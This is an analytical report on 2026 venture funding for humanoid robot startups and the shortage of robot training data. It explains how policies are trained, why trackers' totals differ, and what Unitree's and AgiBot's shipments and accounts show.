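# Venture investment in humanoid robots in 2026 and the shortage of robot training data

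## Humanoid robots and how they learn

By November 30, 2026, venture investors had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot startups since January, more than double the full-year record set in 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reported this figure, from the data company Dealroom, in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*. In the same article, the founders of Dexory, a British company whose robots scan warehouse shelves, agreed that physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the world through a machine, lags far behind chatbots. Co-founder Oana Jinga said this is because the industry doesn't have "enough data to train it properly."

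### The human shape and the case for wheels

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, though some companies and databases also count machines with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. China's new national standards do the same, according to an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM whose talk appears in Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026). An industry alliance counted 91 new humanoid models worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Li Yan's *具身智能的“形态之争”* (2026), a Chinese article on the competition between wheeled and legged designs. Of these, 44 had wheels, 41 had two legs, and six had wheeled legs or some other form. This was the first time wheeled models had outnumbered two-legged ones.

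The argument for giving robots a human shape is that stairs, door handles, shelves and tools all fit human bodies, so a robot with a similar body could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. It could also take over many different jobs. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a critical essay from September 2025 by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quotes the head of the humanoid maker Figure describing the choice as one between millions of kinds of robot with one task each and one humanoid with millions of tasks. The second option would appeal to investors because one product would have all of manual work as its market. Tesla's chief executive has suggested that the company's Optimus humanoid could bring in $30 trillion.

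Agility Robotics, which sells a two-legged robot, argues in *Why Humanoid Robots Need Legs* that legs can cross curbs and cable covers, and that a robot that balances actively can reach high while taking up little floor space. But Agility concedes that wheels are better for moving heavy loads over long flat surfaces. RethinkX, a research group that expects the humanoid form to dominate for at least a decade, also grants that wheels may already be cheaper in a flat, single-story warehouse.

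Most of the paying work at present is on flat floors. Li says manufacturers like wheels because a walking robot has to balance, steer and handle objects all at once, and a small shift in its weight disturbs the arms. A wheeled base is steadier, runs longer on a battery and needs less maintenance, though a threshold or a flight of stairs can stop it. Falls are another worry. Brooks, whose own company builds wheeled warehouse robots and so has a stake, points out that weight grows with the cube of height. By that reckoning, a robot twice as tall needs about eight times the energy to stay upright, and much of that energy goes into flailing metal limbs if it falls. Brooks advises people to keep three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Xu, the SAIC-GM engineer, also prefers wheels for now and says the main problems with two-legged models are stability and time between breakdowns.

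McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* estimates that the human hand has roughly 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and that most robot hands have far fewer. Brooks says that nobody has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the dominant robot hand is still the parallel gripper of the 1960s, which has two fingers that open and close. More radical critics would drop the human form altogether. The founder of a company that makes specialized robots asked in *Fortune* whether people would rather have a humanoid wash the dishes or use a dishwasher.

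The investment case for humanoids is that one machine could do many jobs, unlike a dishwasher, which does one. Whether a humanoid can do that depends mostly on how it learns.

### Teaching a robot to fold a towel

A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into its next movements. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but for tasks such as folding a towel they now mostly train them from examples. They usually collect these examples by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers, and makes it fold the towel. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who describes recording the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times and then training a neural network to mimic it.

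*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the policy as π(A | o). Here o is the robot's input at a given instant: the camera images, an instruction such as "fold the towel," and the current positions of its joints. A is a short sequence of motor commands, called an action chunk, that the robot carries out before the policy computes the next chunk. Each instant of a recording supplies one pair, the o at that moment and the A that the human operator produced. A one-minute recording sampled 50 times a second holds about 3,000 pairs. Training adjusts the network until its A comes close to the operator's across all the pairs. Once trained, the policy runs without the operator. The policy in Figure's *Helix* takes in camera pixels and text commands and outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

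Cloth is a demanding test of this method because, as Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains, a towel has no fixed shape to memorize and no single correct place to grasp. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) describes how attempts fail. Sometimes the gripper cannot get under the edge of a towel lying flat, and the robot stays stuck at the first step. In other attempts, the robot lifts the towel, but a slightly misplaced grip leaves it crumpled in a way that hardly appears in the training data, so the policy has little basis for its next move.

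Towels are easy to handle in other respects. Holson notes that folding them takes little force at the wrist, no sense of touch and a precision of only one to three centimeters, so a crude hand can do it. A robot that folds towels well may therefore still be far from able to button a shirt.

### Why internet text is not enough

Chatbots had an enormous supply of ready-made training examples, because any written sentence shows which word follows the ones before it. Text does not give robots such examples. A web page may explain how to bring two corners of a towel together, but it does not record what a camera saw at that moment or how far each joint then moved. Online video supplies the images but not the commands. The roboticist Ken Goldberg makes this point in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, and adds that it is very hard to recover three-dimensional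 motion from a flat picture. The hands in the video are also human, and roboticists call this mismatch between the body that produced the data and the robot that must act the embodiment gap.

Internet data still helps. Many current policies start out as models trained on web images and text, which already connect the word "towel" with what a towel looks like. *RoboICL* (2026) shows roughly how far such knowledge goes. It tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by having it control a robot that folded a towel, put a peg in a hole and built a bridge. Without a demonstration, 11 of 15 trials earned no credit for progress, although the robot could sometimes pick up a corner of the towel. The average progress score was 63 with one demonstration and 79 with three. Even with three demonstrations, three of the five peg trials stalled at the hole, where the camera images barely changed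 after contact.

### Why robots learned to walk first

Robots learned to run and do backflips in simulation, without thousands of hours of teleoperation. A simulated fall does no damage, and Scientific American reports that practice can run thousands of times faster than in the physical world. For walking, the simulator mainly has to reproduce a fairly firm floor and the robot's own body, which its maker designed. Robots can learn by copying motion capture, which is recorded human movement. Kadam and Parsa describe SONIC, a humanoid controller trained on 700 hours of it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a separate layer for movement, a fast controller that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second while slower layers handle the task.

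Simulating how a robot handles objects requires modeling everything it touches. *SimEX* (2026) notes that the result of folding a towel depends heavily on where the gripper grasps the cloth and how it drags it, and that errors build up from one fold to the next. A policy that folds well in a simulator may therefore fail on a real table. This loss of performance is known as the sim-to-real gap.

Simulation can provide much of the training robots need to handle cloth, but so far the move to real robots has taken extra human work. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes an entry in a garment-folding contest that came first of 62 teams in the simulated round and second on real two-armed robots. The transfer required careful camera alignment, deliberately varied training images and extra data from human corrections.

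### Where the examples come from

Jinga told Lichtenberg that the humanoid builders she has met are setting up "robot gyms" and sending people out in goggles and gloves to record their movements. The main sources of training data are these:

- Teleoperation gives exact pairs for the robot in question, but an hour of a person's work yields about an hour of data.
- Wearable capture records people's hand movements and surroundings with worn or handheld devices, with no robot present.
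- Egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's point of view and usually by a camera on the head, is cheaper still but contains no robot commands.
- Simulation produces attempts in bulk, subject to the sim-to-real gap.
- Robots already at work record their own successes and failures on the job.

Datasets are easier to compare in data-years, each equal to the 8,760 hours in a calendar year. By Kadam and Parsa's figures, π0, an influential robot model from 2024, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or 1.1 data-years. LingBot-VLA, from January 2026, used about 20,000 hours, or 2.3 data-years. Its developers reported steady gains as they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Researchers hope to fit scaling laws to such trends. These are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as data, model size or computing power grows.

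Hours are only a rough measure of a dataset's value, however. In early experiments with its RT-1 model, Google found that variety in the data mattered more than volume. A newer design, the world-action model, learns to predict coming video frames as well as actions, so it can use what a video model has already learned about how scenes change. DreamZero, one such model, was trained on only about 500 hours of varied robot data. Its developers report that on unfamiliar tasks it made more than twice as much progress, on average, as leading conventional models.

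Most developers train in two stages. Pretraining gives the model broad experience, often from many robots and tasks, and post-training adapts it to a particular robot or job with fewer examples. Kadam and Parsa found several projects that taught a new task with about 50 demonstrations. Figure similarly taught a robot to fold towels using a model it had already used to handle packages. The company credited the new skill to "only new data" in its announcement of August 12, 2025, which Futurism's *Existential Choring* reproduces. The shortage that Jinga describes could therefore be in either stage. A company short of post-training data can send a few operators to a customer's site for a week, while one short of pretraining data may need years of recordings from many places.

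### How to read a success rate

Developers usually report results as a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) reports that a robot folded a pair of trousers in 14 of 20 trials, or 70 percent. With so few trials, a standard statistical formula shows that the result is compatible with a true rate of about 48 to 85 percent. Many papers also report a progress score, which gives credit for steps completed. The same trials score 77 percent on that measure, but a customer who wants folded trousers will care mainly about the success rate.

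Test conditions can matter more than either number. Kadam and Parsa review an experiment on two well-known models that had each scored above 90 percent on a standard simulated test. When the experimenters moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both scores fell to zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which a robot folds the four shirts from its training data and then four new ones, on the familiar tabletop and on others. Companies rarely give this much detail with their own figures. Li reports one Chinese manufacturer's claim of 90 percent success after as few as 50 examples, and cautions that its meaning depends on how hard the task was, how many trials the company ran and how often a person stepped in.

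### Venture rounds and valuations

Humanoid startups have to pay for all this data collection well before their robots bring in revenue, and most get the money from venture rounds. In a round, a private company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. The names of the rounds roughly follow the company's age, starting with a seed round and continuing with Series A, B, C and so on. The post-money valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones.

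SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) gives an example of how investment differs from valuation. Investors paid $152 million for shares in the company, Humanoid, and the $1.35 billion valuation applies their price per share to all of its shares. If that valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the new cash, they bought about 11 percent of the company, which was valued at roughly $1.2 billion before the investment. Dealroom's total of nearly $12 billion adds up investments like the $152 million, so it measures what investors have put in and doesn't directly measure what the companies earn.

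## What the $12 billion counts

The figure of nearly $12 billion comes from Dealroom, which keeps a database of startups and their funding. It is the sum of announced venture rounds in companies that the database tags "Humanoid". The tag applies to the whole company, so if a tagged company also makes robot arms, the venture money it spends on the arms is counted too. Companies without the tag are excluded, even if their software runs inside humanoids.

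### From July to November

Dealroom's page on humanoid robotics listed $8.7 billion for the year through July 22, 2026. The 2026 total had not yet doubled the 2025 record in July but had more than doubled it by November 30, so the record must be between about $4.4 billion, half the July total, and $6 billion, half the November total that Lichtenberg reported.

The totals also suggest investment slowed. Companies announced about $43 million a day in the 203 days to July 22. Over the next 131 days, Dealroom's total rose by about $3.3 billion, or $25 million a day. But Neura Robotics' $1.4 billion round in June explains part of the drop. Without it, the earlier pace was about $36 million a day.

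Late reporting probably explains more of it, because databases often add rounds weeks or months after they happen. In March, *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), from the venture firm F-Prime, put 2025 investment in robotics as a whole at $20.3 billion. By November, F-Prime had raised that figure by 9 percent, to $22.1 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*. Its totals for 2022 to 2024 had barely moved. Dealroom's count for the autumn of 2026 may well grow too.

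Trackers can also give different dates for the same round. TechNode's *D-Robotics raises $400 million in Series C funding* (2026) reported on September 18 that the Chinese company D-Robotics had completed a $400 million Series C. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a $400 million Series C on November 30 for "Digua Robotics," apparently the same company under its Chinese name. Anyone who combined the two sources without noticing the match would count the money twice.

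Investors still seemed interested in robots over the summer. Robotics startups of all kinds raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase database figures cited in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*.

### How Neura's round became $1.4 billion

Neura Robotics, based in Metzingen, Germany, makes what it calls cognitive robots, including a humanoid named 4NE-1. On June 10, it announced a Series C with "a total round size of up to $1.4 billion." The full amount depends on the company meeting performance milestones, according to Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026). *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026), from Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, says the round "could bring in" that much and calls it the largest financing round ever in Germany.

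Other accounts left out the qualification. The day after the announcement, Curry (2026) wrote in *Germany's Neura Robotics Hits $7B Valuation* that Neura had raised $1.4 billion, and Faisal gives the same figure when describing F-Prime's data. Dealroom appears to have counted the maximum too, since its page attributed 16 percent of the $8.7 billion July total, or about $1.4 billion, to Neura.

Neura's announcement does not separate the money investors paid at the start from the money they promised for later. If only half the money arrives, the July total falls to $8.0 billion and the November total to a little over $11 billion. The 2026 total would still be far above that of 2025, but the $700 million reduction is larger than almost any other company's entire round.

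Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, led the round. The other investors include Nvidia, Amazon, Qualcomm, the European Investment Bank and the German parts makers Bosch and Schaeffler. Several of them also do business with Neura. Amazon's representative said in the announcement that the company was providing capital and infrastructure technology, and Schaeffler's chief executive called his company a technology partner as well as an investor. Some of the investment may therefore come back to the investors as orders for chips, computing or parts. Such companies have good reasons to invest even if they are unsure that Neura will make much money.

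NEURA was valued at about $7 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Next Web's *NEURA Robotics raises up to $1.4B in record robotics round*. If that valuation is post-money and includes the full $1.4 billion, the new investors are buying a fifth of the company.

Neura plans to spend the money on mass production, aiming for millions of robots by 2030, and on more "Neura Gyms," where robots practice in physical surroundings and record what happens. Curry reports a plan to build 6,000 humanoids in 2026. GTAI lists creating a robotics dataset among the planned uses of the money. So part of the year's largest round is going toward easing the data shortage that Dexory's Oana Jinga described, though Neura has not said how much.

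The company also says its "existing orderbook and strategic deployment pipeline" exceed $1 billion. That figure combines orders with business that Neura hopes to win, so it gives little idea of how much customers have agreed to buy. In the same announcement, one investor mentions a "multi-billion Euro order book," which is hard to reconcile with the company's figure.

### Two-thirds of the money went to China

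About two-thirds of Dealroom's July total, or roughly $5.8 billion, went to companies in China. Companies in the United States received 15 percent, or about $1.3 billion. Neura received 16 percent, and all other companies received about $200 million.

Chinese data suggest that even $5.8 billion may be conservative. The investment database ITJuzi counted 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) of financing for Chinese "embodied AI" in the first half of 2026, five times the total a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). The money came from 322 deals averaging about $43 million each. Embodied AI is a much broader category than humanoids, however, because it covers any AI-powered robot that perceives and acts in the physical world.

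Definitions can't be the whole explanation, however. Crunchbase counted $13.2 billion in funding for all Chinese robotics companies outside defense in the first nine months of the year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les levées de fonds dans la robotique s'envolent, les usines européennes ralentissent* (2026), an AI-compiled French news summary. ITJuzi found more in six months, though its category should be smaller. This is likely in part because ITJuzi, a Chinese database, picks up local deals that foreign ones miss. It may also count kinds of financing that Crunchbase leaves out.

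Yicai attributes the boom to progress in AI models, government support and hopes that leading companies would soon go public. Investors also returned quickly to companies they had already backed. The venture firm HongShan took part in 20 rounds at 14 companies in six months. The number of Chinese firms worth over 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) rose from three at the end of 2025 to 22 by July. Liu Yinghang, a partner at the advisory firm Scale Partners, told Yicai that robots used only for demonstrations, marketing and research would have only short-term commercial value, and that "the bubble will only get bigger" if valuations kept rising.

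China's lead is much smaller in robotics as a whole. Dealroom's figures show China with more than four times as much humanoid investment as the United States, but Crunchbase's nine-month figure for all robotics was $12.1 billion for the United States, almost level with China's. American investors have put a good deal of money into machines built for one kind of work. Le Fil Robotique cites Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction vehicles and raised $600 million in October, and Path Robotics, which makes welding robots and raised $300 million in November. American investors have also backed companies that sell software for many kinds of robot.

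### The year's largest rounds

According to Faisal, roughly four of every five dollars invested in robotics went into rounds of $100 million or more. Tech.eu's *Robotics funding in H1 2026* (2026) found that the ten largest rounds accounted for 95 percent of the money European robotics companies raised in the first half of the year. A few decisions about which companies to tag can therefore change the humanoid total considerably.

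The table shows some of the largest rounds of 2026 and how clearly each company fits the tag. *Humanoid Robot Startup Funding 2025-2026*, New Market Pitch's list of rounds at companies that make little besides humanoids, gives the 2026 figure for the American maker Apptronik. Reuters' *Robotics startup Humanoid raises $152 million Series A round* covers the British company Humanoid.

| Company | Base | Raised in 2026 | Fit with a "Humanoid" tag |
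|---|---|---|---|
| Neura Robotics | Germany | Up to $1.4 billion at about $7 billion | Tagged, though it also makes other robots |
| Dogotix | China | $900 million | Part of the carmaker XPeng, so it may not count as venture-backed |
| Apptronik | United States | $520 million | Clear |
| Agile Robots | Germany | $500 million at $8.5 billion | Uncertain: it makes arms and mobile robots as well as humanoids |
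| Genesis AI | France and United States | $500 million at $3.5 billion | Uncertain: it is developing a dexterous robot called Eno |
| D-Robotics | China | $400 million | Doubtful: it supplies technology for robots |
| Sunday Robotics | United States | $165 million | Likely: F-Prime lists it with humanoid makers |
| Humanoid | United Kingdom | $152 million at $1.35 billion | Likely, though its robots have wheels |

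Agile Robots and Genesis AI both announced their rounds in November. If both companies carry the tag, they account for $1 billion, or about 30 percent, of what Dealroom added after July 22. If neither does, other companies must have raised that amount. Agile Robots has a higher valuation than Neura but raised less, $500 million compared with up to $1.4 billion. If Agile Robots' $8.5 billion valuation is post-money, investors in the round got about 6 percent of the company.

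The Apptronik round raises the different problem of when to count the money. The company's Series A totaled $935 million, according to robotsandstartups in *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A*, but it had raised about $415 million of this before 2026. A tracker that dates the whole round by its final closing would move that money from 2025 to 2026, which would inflate the growth between the two years by lowering the 2025 total as well as raising the 2026 total.

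Humanoid's robots roll on wheels, and Bosch will manufacture them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*. Whether a database counts the company therefore depends on how broadly it defines "humanoid." The company claims 34,000 pre-orders. Reuters confirms that its $1.35 billion valuation is post-money, so the new investors got about 11 percent of the company. They include Bosch and Schaeffler, which also invested in Neura. This suggests that the parts makers want to supply the industry whichever robot maker succeeds.

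Several large Chinese makers also raised money at multibillion-dollar valuations. Dotson (2026), in *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding*, reported in June that AI² Robotics and X Square Robot had each reached a valuation of $2.8 billion. X Square's backers include Meituan, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi, four of China's largest technology companies. Yicai puts the valuations of two other makers, Galbot and Galaxea AI, above 20 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion).

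### Why other trackers get different totals

New Market Pitch, which sells market research, counts far less money than Dealroom. It includes a company only if humanoids make up more than 80 percent of its business, and it requires a disclosed sale of shares worth at least $300,000. A robot must have a human-like torso and two arms or hands, so wheels are allowed. On this definition, 15 companies raised $4.40 billion in 20 deals in the year to June 8, 2026. The part that fell in 2026 was about $2.80 billion, according to the same firm's New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the humanoid robotics market?*

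Dealroom's July total was about three times as large. Timing explains some of the gap, since New Market Pitch stopped counting two days before Neura announced its round. If Neura passed the 80 percent test, adding its full $1.4 billion would bring New Market Pitch's total to $4.2 billion, still less than half of Dealroom's. Other companies also raised money between June 8 and July 22, but much of the remaining difference probably comes from firms that make humanoids alongside other products or supply parts to humanoid makers.

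The totals for 2025 are easier to compare because the year is over, but they also differ. The robotics branch of IEEE, a professional society, put investment at roughly $3 billion, as quoted in State of AI Report's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. PitchBook's database showed $6.1 billion, according to Peony's *15 Robotics VCs in the US*. F-Prime also arrived at $6.1 billion, but it counted different companies.

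| Tracker | What it counts | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, quoted by State of AI Report | Humanoid robots | About $3 billion |
| New Market Pitch | Companies with more than 80 percent of their business in humanoids | $3.87 billion |
| Dealroom | Venture-backed companies tagged "Humanoid" | $4.4 billion to $6 billion, as worked out above |
| PitchBook, quoted by Peony | Humanoid robotics | $6.1 billion |
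| F-Prime | Humanoids and general robot software, without China | $6.1 billion |

PitchBook's total came from 139 deals, while New Market Pitch counted only 25. If the larger list contains all the deals on the smaller one, the other 114 add about $2.2 billion, an average of about $20 million each. A broad definition brings in many small companies, but a few big ones affect the total more. F-Prime's total covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel, but it still reaches $6.1 billion because it includes companies that make general-purpose AI models for robots. Thirteen rounds of $100 million or more made up about $5.8 billion of that total.

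PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics Physical AI VC Trends Preview* divides robotics into eight segments, such as industrial robots and defense, but none for humanoids. Anyone using it to total humanoid investment has to pick humanoid makers out of the other segments, and people will disagree about companies like Agile Robots.

Dealroom's own figure for 2025 seems to have changed as well. The blog Mean CEO cites coverage by the news site Sifted that put it at $3.2 billion, at least a quarter below the range implied by Dealroom's later statements. Sifted may have written before the year ended, or Dealroom may since have added rounds and tagged more companies. Comparing the new total for 2026 with the old one for 2025 would make investment appear to have nearly quadrupled. The claim that it more than doubled is safer because Dealroom gave both of those figures at the same time.

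Estimates of the market's size vary widely among these trackers, but all those that cover more than one year show steep growth. New Market Pitch's and F-Prime's totals both roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. By early June 2026, New Market Pitch's total for the year had reached 72 percent of its total for all of 2025.

### Money outside the total

Companies that make only robot software seem to be mostly outside Dealroom's figure. Skild AI, an American company that develops AI models for many types of robot, raised $1.4 billion in January. Dealroom's July total for all American humanoid companies was about $1.3 billion, which should include Apptronik's $520 million, so it cannot include all of Skild's round. Faisal lists two other large software rounds, $1 billion for Physical Intelligence and $700 million for FieldAI. Together the three companies raised $3.1 billion, about a quarter of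 the $12 billion humanoid total, and some of their work may end up in humanoids.

The same may apply to companies that sell training data. GenRobot AI, a Beijing company that provides data infrastructure for robot developers, raised $100 million (TechNode, *Robot-training data startup GenRobot AI raises $100 million in Series A+ funding*, 2026). Yicai names large-scale data collection as one of the three main areas attracting investment in China, along with AI models and the ability to deliver products. The humanoid total can't be used to measure how much investors are spending on the data shortage, because it combines Neura's gyms with factories and salaries and may leave out specialists such as GenRobot.

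Dealroom's figure also excludes what large companies spend on robots from their own funds. Tesla does not sell shares in Optimus to venture investors, so the former car plant that HumanoidMegaHub says it is converting to build the robot adds nothing to the total. Hyundai's spending on Boston Dynamics, which it owns and which makes the Atlas humanoid, is not counted either. HumanoidMegaHub also reports that Schaeffler is putting €400 million into humanoids and that Amazon has its own robot model running on 500 machines. The total does include what Schaeffler and Amazon invested in the Neura round, because it counts money a company uses to buy shares in a startup but not money it spends on robots itself.

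The total also excludes money raised through stock-market listings, such as the roughly $900 million that the Chinese maker Unitree raised in Shanghai in August and any money Agility Robotics raises from its listing. Unitree's listing raised more than most of the venture rounds in the table. As companies mature, more of their funding will come from listings, so a venture total could fall even as the industry raises more money overall.

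### Humanoids within robotics and AI

Faisal reports that F-Prime counted $50.7 billion raised across robotics by the end of September and expected $60.7 billion for the full year. Nearly $12 billion would be about a fifth of the full-year figure. But F-Prime includes self-driving cars, and Waymo alone announced a $16 billion round, more than all the humanoid startups raised together. Crunchbase, which counts more narrowly, reports $27 billion over nine months for the three leading countries, China, the United States and Germany. If Dealroom's humanoid total grew evenly after July, it reached about $10.4 billion by the end of September, nearly two-fifths of Crunchbase's figure. Comparisons between totals from different databases are only rough.

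Humanoid startups raise little money compared with AI startups in general. Venture investors put $297 billion into startups of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, and 80 percent went to AI, according to Crunchbase figures quoted in *Market snapshot · April 2026* (jahangeerm, 2026). The AI share comes to about $238 billion. Humanoid startups raised about 5 percent of that amount in eleven months.

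Developers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already received far more investment than humanoid startups in 2025. The research firm CB Insights counted more than $200 billion of AI investment that year, according to robotsandstartups, and 41 percent of it went to these developers. That is at least $82 billion, or roughly 14 to 19 times what humanoid startups received on Dealroom's figures. Jinga blames a lack of data for physical AI's lag behind chatbots, but the difference in funding may also have contributed. Funding and data are connected, since robot companies have to pay for most of their data.

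Still, investors have committed far more than some observers expected. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, had predicted that humanoid investment would trail off because the hardware was expensive and there was little evidence of robots in regular use. It later graded the prediction a miss, saying it had been wrong in "assuming capital would wait for the evidence," but it still considers the commercial question open. Sanjay Aggarwal, the F-Prime partner who wrote the firm's report, cautions that enthusiasm for humanoids is running ahead of what they can do in production. The best evidence on that point is the largest makers' sales, customers and profits.

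## China's largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree

AgiBot and Unitree ship more humanoid robots than any other companies. Unitree started in Hangzhou in 2016 and became known for its four-legged robots, or robot dogs. AgiBot started in Shanghai in 2023. Chinese startups received about two-thirds of the humanoid investment counted by Dealroom. The two makers' sales show what customers currently want from humanoid robots.

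### Shipments in 2026

Makers worldwide shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported these figures, from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). AgiBot led with 28.8 percent of the quarter's shipments, ahead of Unitree with 26.1 percent and UBTECH, a Hong Kong-listed maker from Shenzhen, with 19.8 percent. In the first half of the year, AgiBot had 43 percent, Unitree 31 percent and UBTECH 4.4 percent (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

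AgiBot's share fell mainly because other makers shipped more robots. The percentages imply that AgiBot shipped about 4,600 in the third quarter, down from an average of 4,850 a quarter in the first half. UBTECH shipped about 3,200 in the third quarter, up from roughly 1,000 in the entire first half. That increase accounts for more than half of the market's growth over its first-half quarterly average.

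Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), which also relays Counterpoint's findings. This is hard to reconcile with UBTECH's surge, because in August Counterpoint described UBTECH's customers as mostly car and electronics manufacturers. UBTECH may have found new kinds of customers over the summer, or some of its factory orders may be counted in another category.

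Humanoid shipments are running ahead of most forecasts. Makers need to ship only 12,000 in the last quarter to meet Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 for 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 this year. The five largest makers, all Chinese, had already shipped around 32,500 by the end of September.

### What counts as a shipment

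Counterpoint does not publicly define a shipment, even on its page for Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipment Tracker & Forecasts Q4 2025* (2026), which lists the tables that subscribers receive. The firm seems to use "shipments" and "installations" for the same thing, although "installations" sounds like a stricter measure. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counts installations. In the August forecast, 50,000 shipments represent growth of 210 percent, which implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025.

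A shipped robot may not have a user yet. It may be waiting for a customer's approval, or it may belong to a rental company that has no booking for it. About 300 of the humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025 apparently had not been sold by December. The company sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Five of those were sold in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which leaves 5,217 for 2025. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 that year.

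The research firm Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 robots in 2025 and ranked AgiBot first with 5,168, TechNode (2026) reported. Unitree claims first place in its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public. If Unitree's own count is right, Omdia missed nearly a quarter of Unitree's shipments.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ just as widely. The table uses figures from Counterpoint, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* and a September article by Yicai.

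| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | About 8,400 | About 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | More than 22,000 | About 9,700 | More than 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | More than 8,600 | – |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, China | More than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | – | – |

Smart Analytics Global, IDC and Counterpoint all estimate that shipments grew to about four to five times the level of a year earlier, and all three put AgiBot ahead of Unitree. The Chinese alliance's total is much higher, probably because it includes machines the research firms leave out.

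Shipment figures are also a poor guide to value, because a small humanoid counts the same as a full-size factory robot. Counterpoint mentions a small model from the Chinese company Noetix that costs less than $1,600 and is meant for companionship and play.

### Unitree's sales and profits

Unitree's prospectus also contains its accounts for 2023 to 2025. The table combines the unit sales above with the revenue and profit figures reported in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (Zhang, 2026). Amounts are in millions of yuan, and one million yuan is about $147,000.

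| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 410 | 5,217 |
| Revenue from humanoids | 3 | 107 | 868 |
| Revenue from robot dogs | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| Total revenue | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
| Net profit | –11 | 95 | 278 |

Humanoids overtook robot dogs as Unitree's main source of revenue only in 2025. Excluding one-off items, profit that year was 590 million yuan, or 35 percent of revenue, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026). The gross margin was 60 percent, which is unusually high for a hardware company and weakens the argument that humanoids cost too much to build to sell at a profit.

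The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, which attributes the drop to Unitree making its own core components. Part of the drop also reflects a shift to smaller models. In 2023, Unitree's only humanoid was the full-size H1, priced at nearly 600,000 yuan. It then added the medium-sized G1, which still makes up most of its humanoid shipments, and the compact R1.

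Prices have probably kept falling. Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 56 percent from a year earlier to 1.817 billion yuan, and its net profit more than tripled to 387 million yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's figures suggest that the company shipped about 11,200 humanoids in those nine months, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. If sales of robot dogs kept up last year's pace, the remaining revenue is at most 115,000 yuan, or about $17,000, per humanoid. This is a rough estimate that mixes two sources, but Unitree clearly needs to ship many more robots than before to add the same amount of revenue.

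### Who buys Unitree's humanoids

Research and education account for 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's report on the filing. The prospectus lists universities, research institutes, technology companies and independent developers as users of its robots. A university laboratory may buy a G1 to study balance or test a new control policy, and a college may buy one to teach programming, neither of which requires the robot to do a job more cheaply than a person.

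These are real sales at a good profit, and many of the buyers are outside China. But they give little evidence of whether a humanoid is worth its cost in a warehouse. If the 73.6 percent share held for all of 2025, all other buyers together, including performers, shops and factories, spent about 230 million yuan, or $34 million, on Unitree humanoids. According to Dealroom, venture investors put at least $4.4 billion into humanoid startups that year.

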